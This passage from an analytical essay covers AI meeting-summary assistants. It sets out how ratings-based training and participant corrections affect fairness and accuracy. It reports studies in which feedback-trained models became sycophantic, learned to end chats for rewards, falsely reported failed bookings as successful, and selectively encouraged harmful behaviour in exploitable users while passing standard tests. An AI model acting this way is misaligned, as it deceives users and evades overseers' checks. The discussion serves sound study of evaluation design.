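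A star rating for each meeting adds another problem, because it measures how many participants are satisfied. If the summary reports that the hiring committee agreed on the favourite, Colin, Ruth, Hal and Bea may approve and Danuta may not. The summary would then have an 80% approval rate, and Danuta, the only person whose position it got wrong, would look like an outlier.

### Training on approval

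Ratings can do more damage when a developer trains a model to earn high ones. Developers already tune models on paid raters' preferences, but users' ratings are free and far more plentiful. Training on ratings can affect a firm even if its vendor doesn't train on the firm's data, because an assistant built on a general-purpose model may inherit behavior the model learned from consumers' ratings.

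The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

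The ratings may not be solely to blame, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its assessment an early one. The failure of the checks before release is more instructive. Test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. OpenAI had written earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A firm that chose its meeting assistant by thumbs ratings could make the same mistake.

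*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off in a live product, Meta's chatbot. People gave heart reactions to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, and the researchers used these reactions to train a reward model that predicted which responses would get a heart. They then tuned three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the predicted heart no weight in one version, a little in another and more in the third.

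| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models had learned to end conversations because people often give a heart when they end one. In some cases the third version said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first. That would be a serious fault in an assistant that is supposed to ask whether anyone has something to add.

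According to the paper's introduction, hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16% drop in the helpfulness score. That score came from another reward model, so it may not match what users would have said. The gain in hearts was also small in absolute terms, from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 responses, and it was largest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. People may reward different things in meeting minutes.

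Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found worse behaviour in simulations. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs ratings from users played by language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to falsely report that the booking had succeeded. Bea is in much the same position when she reads the summary, because she can't penalise an omission she has no way of noticing.

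In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while it treated the rest properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In most settings, the simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiments show that such training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it does so with real people.

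People also give feedback without clicking anything, for example by asking again in different words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found such feedback in more than half of users' messages late in long conversations. Using this feedback to improve a model had mixed results.

None of these experiments involved a group, so their relevance to meetings is an inference. An example with invented numbers shows how the problem could arise. Suppose an assistant can write either a short summary that reports agreement or a longer one that includes Danuta's objection. Her four colleagues approve of the short one 90% of the time and the longer one 80% of the time. Danuta never approves of the short one and always approves of the longer one. If all five rate every summary, the longer version has the higher approval rate, 84% to 72%. If only the four colleagues rate, the short version has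 the higher rate, 90% to 80%. The short version also comes out ahead if Danuta rates fewer than 40% as many summaries as each of the others.

If only the host, Colin, receives the summary, the model would learn from his feedback alone. It could then learn to write minutes that describe him as decisive, or to make suggestions that repeat his opinion. The experiment with the 2% suggests that a model might even learn to do this only for hosts who reward it, and a test with an imaginary neutral host would not detect that.

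### What users notice that experts miss

Participants can still find problems that nobody else would look for. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites research in which expert audits missed serious faults that users quickly found after release. Some harms arise only in a particular setting, or are recognizable only to people who know it. An auditor might accept "Danuta raised a concern about references" as a fair summary, but Hal would know that "references" means a formality in this firm, and that the wording makes her objection sound trivial.

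*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes cases where users with no formal role investigated software together. It attributes their success to their own experience of the harm and their knowledge of how people use the software day to day. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) compares who took part in four such efforts on Twitter and how they divided the work.

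Working together helps participants find bias because a single error looks like bad luck. Suppose remote members of ten teams compare their minutes and notice that the assistant often credits their remarks to whoever spoke next in the conference room. None of them could have established that pattern alone. People can compare examples publicly on Twitter, but minutes are usually confidential, so employees need the firm's permission and somewhere private to compare them.

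A firm could set aside an hour of paid time for volunteers who often have trouble with the assistant. They would hold a mock meeting, to avoid exposing real discussions, then try to make the assistant omit or misname them and record every mistake it makes. Their list would show what can go wrong but not how often, and case studies of successful user audits don't reveal how many faults users overlooked. A checker should therefore count how often the suspected problem occurs in a random sample of meetings before anyone decides how serious it is.

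### Correcting names during the meeting

*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that corrections can improve a meeting record. It describes a system that labels speakers during the meeting and shows a short running summary of who contributed what. If the system credits Rosa's point to Sara, someone can say, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa." A language model then finds the passage and changes the name. If the audio clip is between 5 and 20 seconds long, the system also saves it as a new example of Rosa's voice, which may prevent later mistakes.

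On the AMI meetings, the system cut the share of speech credited to the wrong person by 52.68% compared with a basic version. Some of the gain probably came from a separate feature that automatically splits passages containing more than one voice. A language model with access to the true transcript simulated the users' corrections, and 78.9% of the sample that He and colleagues checked were accurate. Real participants, by contrast, have imperfect memories and are trying to hold a discussion. In pilot experiments, the researchers were overwhelmed when they tried to talk and follow the full transcript at once, so the system shows a summary.

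The main results combine all speakers, so they don't show whether corrections narrowed the gap between accents or genders. With real users the gap could widen, because the system learns most about the voices that people correct. If Colin fixes every mistake about himself and Danuta doesn't like to interrupt, the software will get better at recognising Colin. Letting members correct one another's entries would help, since Hal could mark a point as Danuta's.

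### A design that depends less on who complains

It is better to ask everyone for a response before the minutes circulate. The assistant drafts an entry for each member with their position, their main reason and any task they accepted. Each member privately receives their own entry with a link to the matching part of the recording. Danuta would then see either her objection or an empty space under her name, and the empty space would be much easier to notice than a sentence missing from a page of text.

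The firm should set a deadline for responses and mark unanswered entries "not confirmed", because a member who doesn't reply may not agree with the record. Members should correct errors in how their remarks were recorded, but not change what they actually said. If Colin regrets a remark and rewrites it, the minutes can keep the original and add his later comment. The firm should keep the recording available until everyone has had a chance to respond, and can then delete it.

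In the invented example, suppose every member checks their own entries and both groups find 60% of the errors. The error rate falls from 10% to 4% for native speakers and from 20% to 8% for accented speakers, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. But the accented speakers would have to correct 12% of their statements, compared with 6% for the native speakers. These checks should therefore supplement repairs to the software, because without repairs the people whose speech it records least accurately will keep having to make the most corrections.

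Asthana and colleagues let seven employees edit their own recaps, but all seven had technical backgrounds, which the researchers suspect made them more tolerant of small errors. The simulation by He and colleagues supports the narrower claim that corrections can repair speaker labels. Neither study compared groups of speakers before and after members confirmed their entries.

The firm also needs to hear from people who never click. Each month it could ask randomly chosen members one question: "Do the minutes state your position on the decision correctly?" A short form is better than having the chair ask. Houtti and colleagues cite an analysis of 39 studies in which people disclosed more to a computer questionnaire than to an interviewer.

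Because people can overlook errors, someone should also compare a random sample of statements with the recordings. In the example, checking 200 statements from each group would find about 20 errors for native speakers and 40 for accented speakers. If the statements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 3 to 17 percentage points, but they aren't, so the real interval would be wider. Dividing each group's error rate in the log by its rate in the sample then gives the share of errors that the group reports, here 30% for native speakers and 10% for accented speakers.

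Reports should show each group's results separately, including the number of statements checked and the number of complaints. Microsoft (2025) lists a dashboard that breaks down Copilot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by group. The dashboard helps to spot a sudden change, but it has the same weakness as the log if some groups rate less often or are more reluctant to criticise.

Finally, a named person outside the chair's control should have to answer each complaint, perhaps within five working days. That person listens to the recording, corrects the minutes and sends the correction to everyone who received the original. At the consulting firm where Houtti and colleagues tried their feedback chatbot, staff had trouble trusting anonymous comments because they couldn't judge the source. Someone who has checked the recording can vouch for a complaint without telling the rest of the team who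 made it.

The same person can turn corrections into tests. With Danuta's consent, the firm should add the clip in which the assistant changed "can't" to "can" to the recordings it replays after every update. A correction like this is also safer for training than a thumbs-up, because anyone can check it against what she said.
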